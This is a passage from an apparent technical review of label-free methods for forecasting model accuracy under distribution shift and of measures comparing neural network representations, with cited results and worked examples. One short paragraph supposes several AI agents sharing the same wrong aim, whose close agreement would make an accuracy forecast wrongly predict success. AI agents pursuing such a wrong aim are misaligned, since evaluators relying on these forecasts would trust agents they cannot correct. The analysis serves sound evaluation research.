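Baek and colleagues compared their method with several others that also need no labels for the new inputs. One uses a model's average confidence as the forecast of its accuracy. Another sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs, then uses the share of new inputs above it as the forecast. A third uses the raw agreement between two models. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points.

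| Shift | ALine-D | Confidence threshold | Average confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (recollected photographs) | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (recollected photographs) | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 (recollected photographs) | 2.06 | 1.14 | 66.2 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| Cell images from new batches | 0.27 | 2.97 | 2.46 | 8.69 |
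| Tumor images from a new hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 7.35 |

ALine-D usually gave the most accurate forecasts, though its lead over the confidence threshold was often small. The check also flagged the two shifts with the largest errors, where agreement had an $R^2$ of only 0.23 (tumor images) and 0.42 (wildlife photographs).

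The result on CIFAR-10.2 is more troubling, because the forecasts were off by nearly four points on average even though agreement was almost perfectly linear ($R^2$ = 0.996). The agreement line had a slope of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the accuracy line. For a model with 92 percent accuracy on familiar data, the agreement line predicts 83 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, and the accuracy line predicts 79 percent. A developer without labels would have had no sign of this difference.

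A broader comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested ten forecasting methods, including this one, on 29 shifted data sets with 1,444 models. Most methods ranked the models well under artificial corruptions such as blur, but generally failed to do so under natural shifts, such as a change of camera location.

### Fine-tuned copies and language models

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained separately for a long time. Developers now more often fine-tune copies of one large base model briefly, and these copies may be too alike for the method to work. If the copies make the same mistakes on new data, they continue to agree while their accuracy falls, so the forecast is too high.

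Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways to make copies of a model differ: giving each copy a readout with different random starting weights, shuffling the training data differently for each copy, and training each copy on a different random tenth of the data. Only the random readouts reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the copies agreed almost as often on new data as on familiar data.

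For corrupted photographs, the average error was 14.6 percent of the true accuracy with random readouts, 37.0 percent with shuffled data and 35.9 percent with different subsets. Random readouts had a smaller advantage for language models. For models fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on sentence pairs from a different data set, the errors were 11.7, 15.4 and 15.5 percent, respectively. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the source of variation matters less when training moves the copies farther from their base model.

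Combining fine-tuned copies of different base models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also worked for language. All the fine-tuned models lay close to one accuracy line. On questions about Amazon reviews, ALine-D's error was 3.6 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for the next best method and 24.4 percent for the confidence threshold. On the sentence pairs, its error was 2.9 percent, slightly worse than the 2.5 percent for raw agreement. These comparisons exclude shifts where agreement failed the linearity check.

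The largest of these language models had about 7 billion weights, and no published test of the method seems to cover the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026. Saxena and colleagues found the method unreliable for base models without fine-tuning, and they left tests on long written answers for later work. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examines a related problem, forecasting without labels how well a language model will do on a new prediction task. Most of the measures it tests, such as a model's own estimate of its performance, correlated little with smaller models' actual performance.

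### When a useful clue becomes misleading

Accuracy on familiar and new data can also move in opposite directions. Suppose cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand in the training photographs, but the new photographs reverse this. A model that relies more on the background will then do better on familiar data and worse on new data.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in practice. They took ten networks trained on the Camelyon17 tumor images and retrained only the readouts, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, further passes slightly raised accuracy on familiar images and lowered it on images from the new hospital. The pattern was much clearer when the training method pushed readouts to rely on different features. They also found reversals,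 to varying extents, in four of five other data sets.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this reversal. When Teney and colleagues kept only the readouts trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the plot showed no visible trend. The models had similar accuracy on familiar data, but their accuracy at the new hospital varied widely. The experiments show that reversals happen in real data, but not how common they are among the models developers would use.

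The linearity check can't catch every reversal. Suppose a clue always points to the right answer on familiar yes-or-no questions and always to the wrong answer on new ones. Three models follow the clue except on a random 3, 5 and 8 percent of questions, where they give the opposite answer. Their accuracies are 97, 95 and 92 percent on familiar questions and 3, 5 and 8 percent on new ones. But each pair agrees exactly as often on the new questions as on the familiar ones. The agreement line is therefore straight, with slope 1 and intercept 0, and the method forecasts accuracies of 97, 95 and 92 percent on the new questions.

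Agreement between models doesn't depend on which answers are right, so no amount of unlabeled data would reveal that a forecast based on it was wrong. Baek and colleagues accept that no method can work for every shift without further assumptions. Their evidence is that agreement and accuracy moved together under the shifts they tested, so the forecasts' reliability depends on how well those shifts represent the ones that occur in use.

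### Do the benchmarks favor the method?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular benchmarks leave out the most dangerous shifts. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading clues, and prove that accuracy-on-the-line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed accuracy-on-the-line, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing such reliance. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that relied on a misleading clue. It learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert only after the diagnosis, so it could miss the patients who most need a tube.

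Re-collected photographs and later satellite images are real shifts, so a developer who expects something similar has reason to use the method. But its success on those benchmarks is weak evidence that it will work in a setting where a cue from training may indicate the wrong answer.

Models' accuracy on familiar data can correlate positively with their accuracy on a new dataset, yet negatively with their accuracy on most of that dataset. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example with 1,800 models trained to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested on X-rays from a new source. Across models, familiar and new accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for a large subset of the new X-rays with the lowest possible correlation. The subset they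 found contained 77 percent of the images and had a correlation of -0.60, so the remaining 23 percent must have produced the positive correlation overall.

Because a search like this might find a negative correlation by chance, the researchers chose the subset using some models and measured the correlation using others. The result also held when the two groups had different architectures, although the strength of the correlation changed. In random subsets, the correlation remained strongly positive. The researchers found a negative correlation in about half of a set of online comments, but in only about 6 percent of a set of sketches. A hospital could thus receive a good forecast of each model's average accuracy, choose the model with the highest forecast, and get worse results for most of its patients.

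### Averages, answers and aims

This method treats a fall in agreement between models as a sign that accuracy has fallen, and it works only if the models make sufficiently different mistakes. In the earlier comparison of two models' answers, close agreement was instead a reason to expect one model to act like the other. Even a perfect forecast of accuracy doesn't show which answers a model will give. The 50 ImageNet classifiers, for example, were almost equally accurate on ObjectNet but often disagreed.

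The line also describes a population of models, so using it to forecast one model's accuracy assumes that the model belongs to that population. On wildlife photographs, Miller and colleagues found that networks first trained on ImageNet fell on a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife data.

The forecast also does not identify the aim behind the answers. If several AI agents had the same wrong aim and acted on it in a new situation, they could agree as closely as agents with the right aim. Their agreement would then support a forecast of success, as with the misleading clue.

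## How internal representations are compared, and what the comparison leaves out

Comparing internal representations might show that two models rely on different clues even when they give the same answers to familiar inputs. If one network groups photographs by the animal in them and another groups them by the background, the numbers inside the networks should differ. Researchers have proposed many ways to compare representations, and *ReSi* alone tests 24.

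For nearly all measures of representational similarity, a researcher first shows two models the same $n$ inputs, picks a layer in each, and records the representations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per unit (artificial neuron). The researcher usually also centers each column by subtracting its average. The seventeenth unit of one model has no particular relation to the seventeenth unit of another, and the models may differ in size, so the measures compare how each model arranges the inputs relative to one another.

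### The main measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. It takes the distance between every two rows of $X$, does the same for $Y$, and correlates the two lists:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \text{corr}\big(\|x_i - x_j\|,\ \|y_i - y_j\|\big)\quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Suppose in one network the distance is 1 between a horse and a zebra, 4 between the horse and a truck, and 4.5 between the zebra and the truck. If another network has distances of 10, 35 and 40 for the same pairs, the order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1.

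Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) brought to the study of neural networks, uses inner products instead. The inner product of two rows multiplies them unit by unit and adds up the results. After centering, it is positive for two inputs that differ from the average in the same direction and negative for two that differ in opposite directions. CKA makes a table of these inner products for each network and computes the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treating each as one long list. This works out to

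$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two tables of inner products are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Procrustes distance asks how closely one set of representations can fit on top of the other. The researcher first scales each centered table so that its squared entries add up to 1. The next step is to find the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings $Y$ closest to $X$, and the distance comes from the differences that remain:

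$$d^2(X,Y) = \min_R \|X - YR\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a table's singular values, which for $X^\top Y$ is the best total match that any rotation can achieve. The squared distance is 0 for a perfect fit and 2 for none. If the networks differ in size, the smaller table can be padded with columns of zeros. Scaling matters, since *ReSi* includes two versions of this measure that differ only in such preparation and finds that they detect different properties of models.

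Mutual nearest neighbors uses only local information. For each input $i$, the researcher lists the $k$ inputs closest to it in the first network, $N_X(i)$, and in the second, $N_Y(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbors that appear on both lists:

$$m(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

With 1,001 inputs and ten neighbors each, unrelated networks would score about 1 percent.

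The measures differ in which changes to a representation they ignore.

| Measure | Rotating, reflecting or reordering the units | Scaling everything equally | Stretching some directions more than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (ordinary distances, rank correlation) | Ignores | Ignores | Registers if the order of distances changes |
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Registers |
| Procrustes distance | Ignores | Ignores after normalization | Registers |
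| Mutual nearest neighbors | Ignores | Ignores | Registers if the neighbors change |
| Canonical correlation analysis | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), in the last row, finds a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It repeats this with further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, then averages the correlations. As a result, it ignores any invertible linear transformation of either representation. One argument for ignoring these transformations is that multiplying a layer's representation by an invertible matrix $Q$ and the next layer's weights by $Q^{-1}$ doesn't change the network's outputs, because the two changes cancel.

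*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues that a similarity measure should ignore only rotation (including reflection and reordering) and uniform scaling. When a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a linear map can usually turn any table of representations into any other. A researcher who used CCA to compare 768-unit layers of BERT on 500 sentences would therefore find a perfect match almost regardless of what the layers did. Uneven scaling can also affect behavior. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of batch normalization, a common step that rescales each unit separately and changes what a network does.

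### Why small components barely count

CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which a representation varies most. Suppose $X$ spreads the inputs along three perpendicular directions with singular values of 10, 1 and 1. The square of a singular value is proportional to the variance in that direction, so the first direction has 100 of the 102 parts of the variance. $Y$ has the same first direction but singular values of 10, 0 and 0, so it has lost everything that $X$ records in the other two. When the directions of two representations coincide, CKA depends only on their singular values, $s_i$ and $t_i$:

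$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum s_i^2 t_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum s_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum t_i^4}} = \frac{10{,}000}{\sqrt{10{,}002}\,\sqrt{10{,}000}} \approx 0.9999$$

The squared Procrustes distance after normalization is

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\,\frac{\sum s_i t_i}{\sqrt{\sum s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum t_i^2}} = 2 - \frac{2 \times 100}{\sqrt{102}\,\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.02$$

The loss is 0.01 percent of the largest possible difference in CKA and 1 percent in Procrustes distance. The gap is this large because CKA depends on the fourth powers of the singular values, while Procrustes distance depends on their squares.

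Even 1 percent may poorly indicate how much the loss affects behavior. If the first direction encodes brightness and the second distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs, a readout could tell the signs apart from $X$ but not from $Y$. Ding and colleagues found experimentally that deleting small components hardly changed CKA, even when the deletion greatly reduced the accuracy of newly fitted readouts.

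CCA makes the opposite error, giving small directions too much weight because it counts all directions equally. If two networks share the direction with singular value 10 but have unrelated noise in their two small directions, their average canonical correlation is only 1/3. No weighting is right for every purpose, because a direction's importance depends on how the readout uses it.

### How simple changes can lower CKA

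CKA can also be much too low. For example, a representation might have 100 independent features, each equal to +1 for half of the inputs and -1 for the rest. Adding 10 to the first feature wherever it is +1 leaves every sign unchanged, so any readout that depends only on the signs of the features gives the same answers as before. But CKA between the original and the changed version is only 0.36, and it drops to 0.10 if 100 is added instead of 10.

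Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general formula for such shifts. Leave a share $\rho$ of the inputs in place and move the representations of all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, CKA with the original approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

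The numerator $\|\bar{x}_S\|^2$ is the squared length of the average representation among the inputs that stayed in place, and $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length over all inputs. The last factor contains the effective number of dimensions, $d = (\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in the $i$-th main direction. $d$ equals the number of directions when all have the same variance. In the example, the formula gives 1 × 1/100 × √100 = 0.1. The result doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. After a large enough shift, the inner products reflect almost only which inputs moved, so CKA depends on how much of the original structure the division between moved and unmoved inputs captures.

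Moving a single input can have the same effect. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 100, moving only one input of average length far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001.

Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the representations of one class of photographs at a time away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, but the same linear readout could classify more than 90 percent of the photographs correctly before and after the move. They also retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers, and in one case made a chart of the scores look like a goblin. When they made all the layers look alike or all look different, accuracy fell only from 85.9 percent to about 85.4 percent.

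Results from deliberately altered networks are weak evidence about ordinary ones, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may never arise in many applications. But they point to earlier research that traced a pattern of high CKA in large networks to a few dominant inputs, so the problem also occurs without tampering. They recommend using several measures together and being especially careful with models whose training is unknown.

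### The same representation with a different readout

A better measure of representations would not solve the main problem, because two models can have identical representations and still behave differently. Suppose two models represent each picture of a cow or camel from the previous section with the same two numbers. The first number is +1 for a cow and -1 for a camel, and the second is +1 for grass and -1 for sand. Model A classifies the animal by the first number and model B by the second. In training, cows always stand on grass and camels on sand, so the models give the same answers. For a picture of a cow on sand, model A answers "cow" and model B answers "camel".

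| Picture | Code | Model A answers | Model B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (training) | (+1, +1) | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand (training) | (-1, -1) | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand (new) | (+1, -1) | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass (new) | (-1, +1) | Camel | Cow |

The models give the same output for every training picture but different outputs for every new one. Since their codes are identical, CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0, both on the training pictures alone and on all four. RSA is also 1 on all four pictures, but it can't be computed on only two, because they give a single distance and nothing to correlate. Collecting more pictures of these kinds would not change the scores.

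The difference lies in a part of the readout that training never uses. Model A's readout weights are (1, 0) and model B's are (0, 1). Each can be split into two parts:

$$(1,0) = \tfrac12(1,1) + \tfrac12(1,-1), \qquad (0,1) = \tfrac12(1,1) - \tfrac12(1,-1)$$

The training pictures have the codes (1, 1) and (-1, -1), so only the first part, which the models share, affects their answers. The codes of the new pictures lie in the perpendicular direction, so only the second part matters, and the models give exactly opposite answers.

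Ordinary training can produce this result. Suppose the two readouts start with different random weights and learn only from the training pictures. Each step adds a multiple of the picture's code to the weights, so they move only along (1, 1). Unless training also penalizes large weights, the part along (1, -1) keeps its random starting value, which determines the answers to the new pictures. Two seeds would have an even chance of giving opposite answers. This may help explain why Saxena and colleagues got the most useful variation between copies of a model by giving the copies' readouts different random weights.

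Comparing the models' outputs can reveal the difference. The CKA between the outputs is 1 on the training pictures but 0 across all four combinations of animal and background. However, this comparison requires pictures of cows on sand or camels on grass, and anyone who has those could instead count how often the models agree.

### When function and representation come apart

The example could be peculiar to models that keep information they don't use. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines how far the problem extends in a kind of network simple enough to analyze completely. One matrix of weights, $W_1$, turns an input $x$ into a representation, and a second, $W_2$, turns the representation into an output, so the network computes $W_2W_1x$. Many pairs of matrices fit the same training data equally well, and the paper derives formulas for all of them.

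Networks that merely fit the data can have almost any representation. In one demonstration, a network solved its task perfectly even though its representations of the training inputs formed the outline of an elephant. Braun and colleagues also varied networks' weights at random while keeping the fit to the data equally good, and RSA scores between networks that computed the same function fluctuated unpredictably. Conversely, a change in the readout can alter the function without altering the representation, as in the example of the cows and camels.

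They then ask what would tie a network's representation to its function. One candidate is robustness to input noise. Random input noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$ to the network's expected error, an amount that depends only on the product of the two matrices. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so this kind of robustness leaves the representation largely undetermined.

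Noise in the weights is different. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit and its output should equal its input, so its two weights must satisfy $w_2w_1 = 1$. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both work. Small random errors in the weights, with equal variance, produce an output error roughly proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. This is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. The most robust choice is therefore to make the weights equal in size, which leaves only their common sign open. In larger networks, the expected error from noise in the weights likewise depends on the size of the representation and the size of the readout separately:

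$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2\right) + \text{constant}$$

Here $P$ is the number of training examples and $X$ has one input per column. Networks that minimize this error can differ in their representations of the training inputs only by a rotation or reflection, which RSA and CKA ignore. Training methods that favor small weights may push networks toward this minimum.

Even this result applies only to the training inputs. If a direction never occurs in them, the formula for the most robust networks does not constrain how those networks respond to it. The single hidden unit in one such network could depend on the animal, and in another on the background. Both networks would represent the training pictures identically and be equally robust to noise in the weights, but they would give different outputs for a cow on sand. Their readouts are the same, and their representations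 differ only on the new pictures. For the same reason, as Braun and colleagues prove, the representations of the training inputs carry no information about how well such a network could do on a second data set.

These theorems cover only linear networks, which are far simpler than any practical AI model. Braun and colleagues studied nonlinear networks through experiments. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then reshaped its representations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. In other tests, they added units that had no effect on the output, duplicated units, or rescaled them. None of these changes affected accuracy, but most made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

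*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a more optimistic result for networks with few spare units. Suppose that a linear map, possibly with a constant shift, turns one network's activity into the other's at two neighboring layers, for every input in the task. Then at least $m/d$ of the individual units must match too, apart from their order and scale, where $m$ is the number of nonlinear units that the task requires and $d$ is the number in the layer. ReLUs, a common kind of nonlinear unit, replace negative values with zero, which puts a kink in the network's response wherever a unit's value crosses zero. If the kinks were in different places, no linear map could also match the next layer. If a task needs 60 units, at least 60 percent must match in a layer of 100, but only 0.6 percent are guaranteed to match in a layer of 10,000. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice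 of measure matters less for hard tasks. The match is guaranteed only for inputs in the task, so even two networks with no spare units could diverge on other inputs.

### Further training

Developers often continue to train a model after comparing it with another. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that a measure that uses only representations can't reliably predict whether two tasks will change the readout in similar ways.

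The proof starts from how a readout learns. For each training example, the change to its weights is proportional to the product of the representation $a$ and the error $e$, which lists the differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. The overlap between the updates from two examples is therefore

$$(a\cdot a')(e\cdot e')$$

If two tasks' errors don't overlap, their updates don't either, however similar the representations are. For example, one task might label pictures as cow or camel, while another labels the same pictures as grass or sand. A shared readout has a score for each of the four labels, but each task counts only its own two. An undecided model shown a cow on grass has the error (-0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) on the first task and (0, 0, -0.5, 0.5) on the second. The inner product of these errors is 0, so the tasks change different weights even though the picture and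 its representation are the same. A measure that uses only representations, such as CKA, gives this pair of tasks the same score as a task compared with itself, so no formula can convert that score into the similarity of the updates.

Sweeney also tested this with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. All the prompts ended with "The answer is", and only the words for the two answers varied, such as Yes and No or True and False. The model's representation just before the answer was therefore the same for every pair of words. The task was to choose which of five other pairs to fine-tune on in order to improve the model most on a given pair. Choosing by similarity of representations was right 20 percent of the time, the same as chance. Choosing by a measure that also used the errors was right 66.7 percent of the time, and choosing by the errors alone was right 72.2 percent of the time.

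On 100 ordinary domains of text, however, representations did about as well as the combined measure, picking the correct candidate out of 24 in 46.3 percent of cases, compared with 45.7 percent for the combined measure. Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is uninformative in general, and the proof covers only the readout and assumes that the tasks share a set of possible outputs. The proof shows that representations can fail to predict the effect of further training, but not how often they do.

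### Nearly the same outputs, different representations

Similar representations don't ensure similar outputs, but under some conditions identical outputs do limit how much representations can differ. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* examines models that have a vector $f(x)$ for each input and a vector $g(y)$ for each possible output, and that give each output a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. Many language models and image classifiers have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and their vectors span the whole representation space, an invertible linear map must connect their representations.

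That guarantee no longer holds when the two models' probabilities are only nearly equal. In the proof, the researchers construct a second model by swapping the labels' vectors and moving the representations of the pictures with them. Each picture remains closest to the right label, but the labels have different neighbors. They then lengthen all the label vectors, which makes both models more certain. As the length increases from 3 to 18, the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much probabilities differ, falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the models' representations never exceeds 0.001.

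When a model is almost certain of its answer, it can rank the unlikely answers in any order with hardly any effect on its output distribution. Suppose one model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.999 for truck, 0.0009 for car and 0.0001 for horse, and another swaps the last two. Their KL divergence is only about 0.002, but the first gives car nine times the probability of horse, and the second does the reverse. If fog made the truck hard to recognize, that difference could determine which answer each model gives.

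Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar rearrangement. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The networks performed about equally well, but the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the outputs were far from identical. The evidence that models can have nearly identical outputs but unrelated representations therefore comes from the constructed models.

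The paper also proposes a stricter way to compare outputs, using the logarithms of the probabilities so that differences between unlikely answers count too. If two models are close enough by this measure, their representations must be similar. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other on both measures, so the freedom the construction leaves for representations to differ may shrink in practice as networks grow.

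### What could be read out

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that similar representations guarantee functional similarity. This result is compatible with the cows and camels example because the paper defines both kinds of similarity by the information a representation contains.

They call two representations, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, similar if each contains all the information about the input $X$ that the other does. In symbols, $I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1) = 0$, which means that someone who knows $Z_1$ would learn nothing more about the input from $Z_2$, and the same must hold with the two exchanged. They are functionally similar for a task $Y$ if the same is true of information about $Y$. When the input determines the right answer, information about the answer can't exceed information about the input, so

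$$I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1) \le I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1) = 0$$

The guarantee covers every task of this kind. Almudévar and Ortega prove a similar result for readouts of limited power, such as linear ones, if maps of the same kind can convert each representation into the other without loss.

The theorem concerns what a perfect readout could extract. Models A and B satisfy its conditions because their codes are identical. A newly fitted readout could identify the animal, or the background, equally well from either model. But model B's own readout uses the background, which can't be inferred from the theorem. Almudévar and Ortega state that functional similarity, as they define it, doesn't require the models' actual readouts to make the same predictions. Their result is useful to a developer who plans to fit a new readout to data from the new setting, but predicting what an existing model will do there also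 requires knowing how its readout works.

The guarantee also depends on which inputs the comparison covers. Suppose one model represents only the animal and another only the background. Each representation contains all the information in the other on the training pictures, because cows always appear on grass there, but neither contains the other's information across all four pictures. The representations with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 10, 0, 0 show that a near-perfect CKA score isn't enough for the guarantee either.

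Almudévar and Ortega tested their account on 58 image models, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. They measured representational similarity by how well a simple map could reconstruct one layer's activity from another's. As this score approached 1, one model's readout became almost certain to keep at least 95 percent of its accuracy when given the other model's representation through a fitted map. Many pairs with much lower scores also met that threshold. In the simpler networks where they made the comparison, CKA and RSA closely tracked the reconstruction score ($R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.91). These tests used a fitted map and measured accuracy on each data set's own task, so they don't show whether the original models would have given the same answers under a distribution shift.

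## Tests of whether similar representations mean similar behavior under shift

Similar representations might predict similar behavior in practice even if they don't guarantee it. Ding and colleagues ran the first direct test. They measured how far apart models' representations were on familiar inputs and checked whether those distances predicted differences in accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The distances predicted these differences moderately well in one case and much less well in three others. A later study found stronger correlations, but it measured representations and behavior on the same inputs.

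### The first direct test

Ding and colleagues studied the hundred BERT models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed, using the HANS category where the models' accuracy varied most. They chose the model with the highest accuracy in that category as the reference and measured how far each model's representations of ordinary MNLI pairs were from the reference's. They then computed the rank correlation between that distance and the gap in HANS accuracy for each of BERT's twelve layers, and averaged the results.

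They used Procrustes distance, CKA and projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). PWCCA is a form of CCA that gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the representation.

Two further collections of models provided harder tests. One had a hundred smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. Their new inputs were sentence pairs that test understanding of antonyms or numbers. The other had a hundred image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and tested on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as added noise or altered contrast. The table gives the average Spearman rank correlations.

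| What differed between the models | New inputs | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | Not computed |

If Kendall's coefficient is $\tau$ and there are no ties, the closer of two randomly chosen models also has the smaller accuracy gap with probability $(1+\tau)/2$. For Procrustes distance on HANS, $\tau$ is 0.40, so the closer model has the smaller gap about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That share falls to 59 percent for antonyms, and to 52 or 53 percent for numbers and corrupted photographs.

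All these predictions were about shifted inputs, but the representations came only from familiar ones. The HANS result therefore shows that representations of familiar inputs can reveal differences between models that their accuracy on those inputs doesn't. But picking the reference model required labels for HANS, so the result doesn't show that someone without labels could find a good model. It would help a developer who already knows that one model handles the new inputs well and wants to find others like it. The result also concerns only average accuracy.

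Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker results. Accuracy may have varied less on the other tests than on HANS, where it ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. It may also be harder to account for differences from pretraining and from fine-tuning at the same time.

The second reason seems plausible. Models with different pretraining seeds already have different representations before fine-tuning, and many of those differences may not matter for the task but could obscure smaller ones that do. The models in the HANS test all started from the same weights, so any difference in their representations arose during the same brief training that made them behave differently. The image classifiers had only one stage of training, but they also started from different random weights. If this explanation is right, distances between representations are most useful for comparing closely related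 models, such as those that started from the same weights.

### Which differences the measures detect

The same paper tests whether the measures detect when a representation loses useful information. The researchers took the last layer of a BERT model and deleted its principal components, the directions in which the representation varies, starting with those that vary least. After each deletion, they fitted a new readout to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once the altered representation was farther from the original than two models with different seeds usually are from each other.

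| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Readout accuracy by then (originally 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the readout had lost more than half its advantage over guessing before CKA showed an unusual change. Ding and colleagues think this insensitivity may also explain why CKA did worst on HANS. CKA depends mostly on the largest components, and the differences that mattered for HANS may have been in smaller ones.

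PWCCA, by contrast, is sensitive to the pretraining seed. It placed the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds farther apart than one model's seventh layer was from any other layer of that model. The researchers first considered this a defect because they expected such models to be essentially the same. But PWCCA then gave the best predictions on HANS, where the relevant differences were those between seeds. Sensitivity to the seed is therefore a defect only if the seed doesn't affect the behavior in question.

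Correlations were much higher when the representations came from different layers. Across 120 layers from ten BERT models, the correlation between distance and the accuracy of new readouts was between 0.76 and 0.91. Predicting accuracy across layers is much easier because early and late layers differ greatly in both their representations and their readout accuracy. For layers of image classifiers, the correlation was only about 0.37 when the new readouts had to identify digits in house numbers. This test involved a change of task, but it measured what a new readout could learn rather than what the original classifiers would do.

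### Strong correlations on the same images

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 image networks on 20 sets of images. Seventeen of the sets show everyday objects and animals, mostly in altered forms such as silhouettes, sketches or photographs with inverted colors. The other three require telling apart textures, flowers or faces. For each set, the researchers fitted a new linear readout to each network's representations and used kappa and other measures to compare the networks' answers on other images from the set. They then checked whether pairs of networks with similar representations also gave similar answers.

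The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for CKA and 0.53 for RSA. It was only 0.22 for CCA and 0.30 for linear predictivity, a measure that neuroscientists often use to compare networks with brains. Linear predictivity fits a linear map from one network's activity to another's and scores how well the map predicts activity on new inputs. It seems too flexible, because a map from a trained network often predicts well even the activity of an untrained one, which has random weights and can't recognize anything.

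The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each comparison took the representations and answers from the same set of images. Most of the images were unlike the networks' training photographs, but the study doesn't test whether similarity on familiar images predicts behavior on unfamiliar ones.

Fitting new readouts also made some correlation almost inevitable. If two networks' representations differ only by a rotation, readouts fitted to each in the same way will usually give the same answers. In the earlier example, where one model labels a cow on sand a cow and the other labels it a camel, this procedure would replace both readouts and count the models as behaving alike. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* shows that this matters in practice. In its study of robot control, the original readouts failed under shift, while new ones recovered the information.

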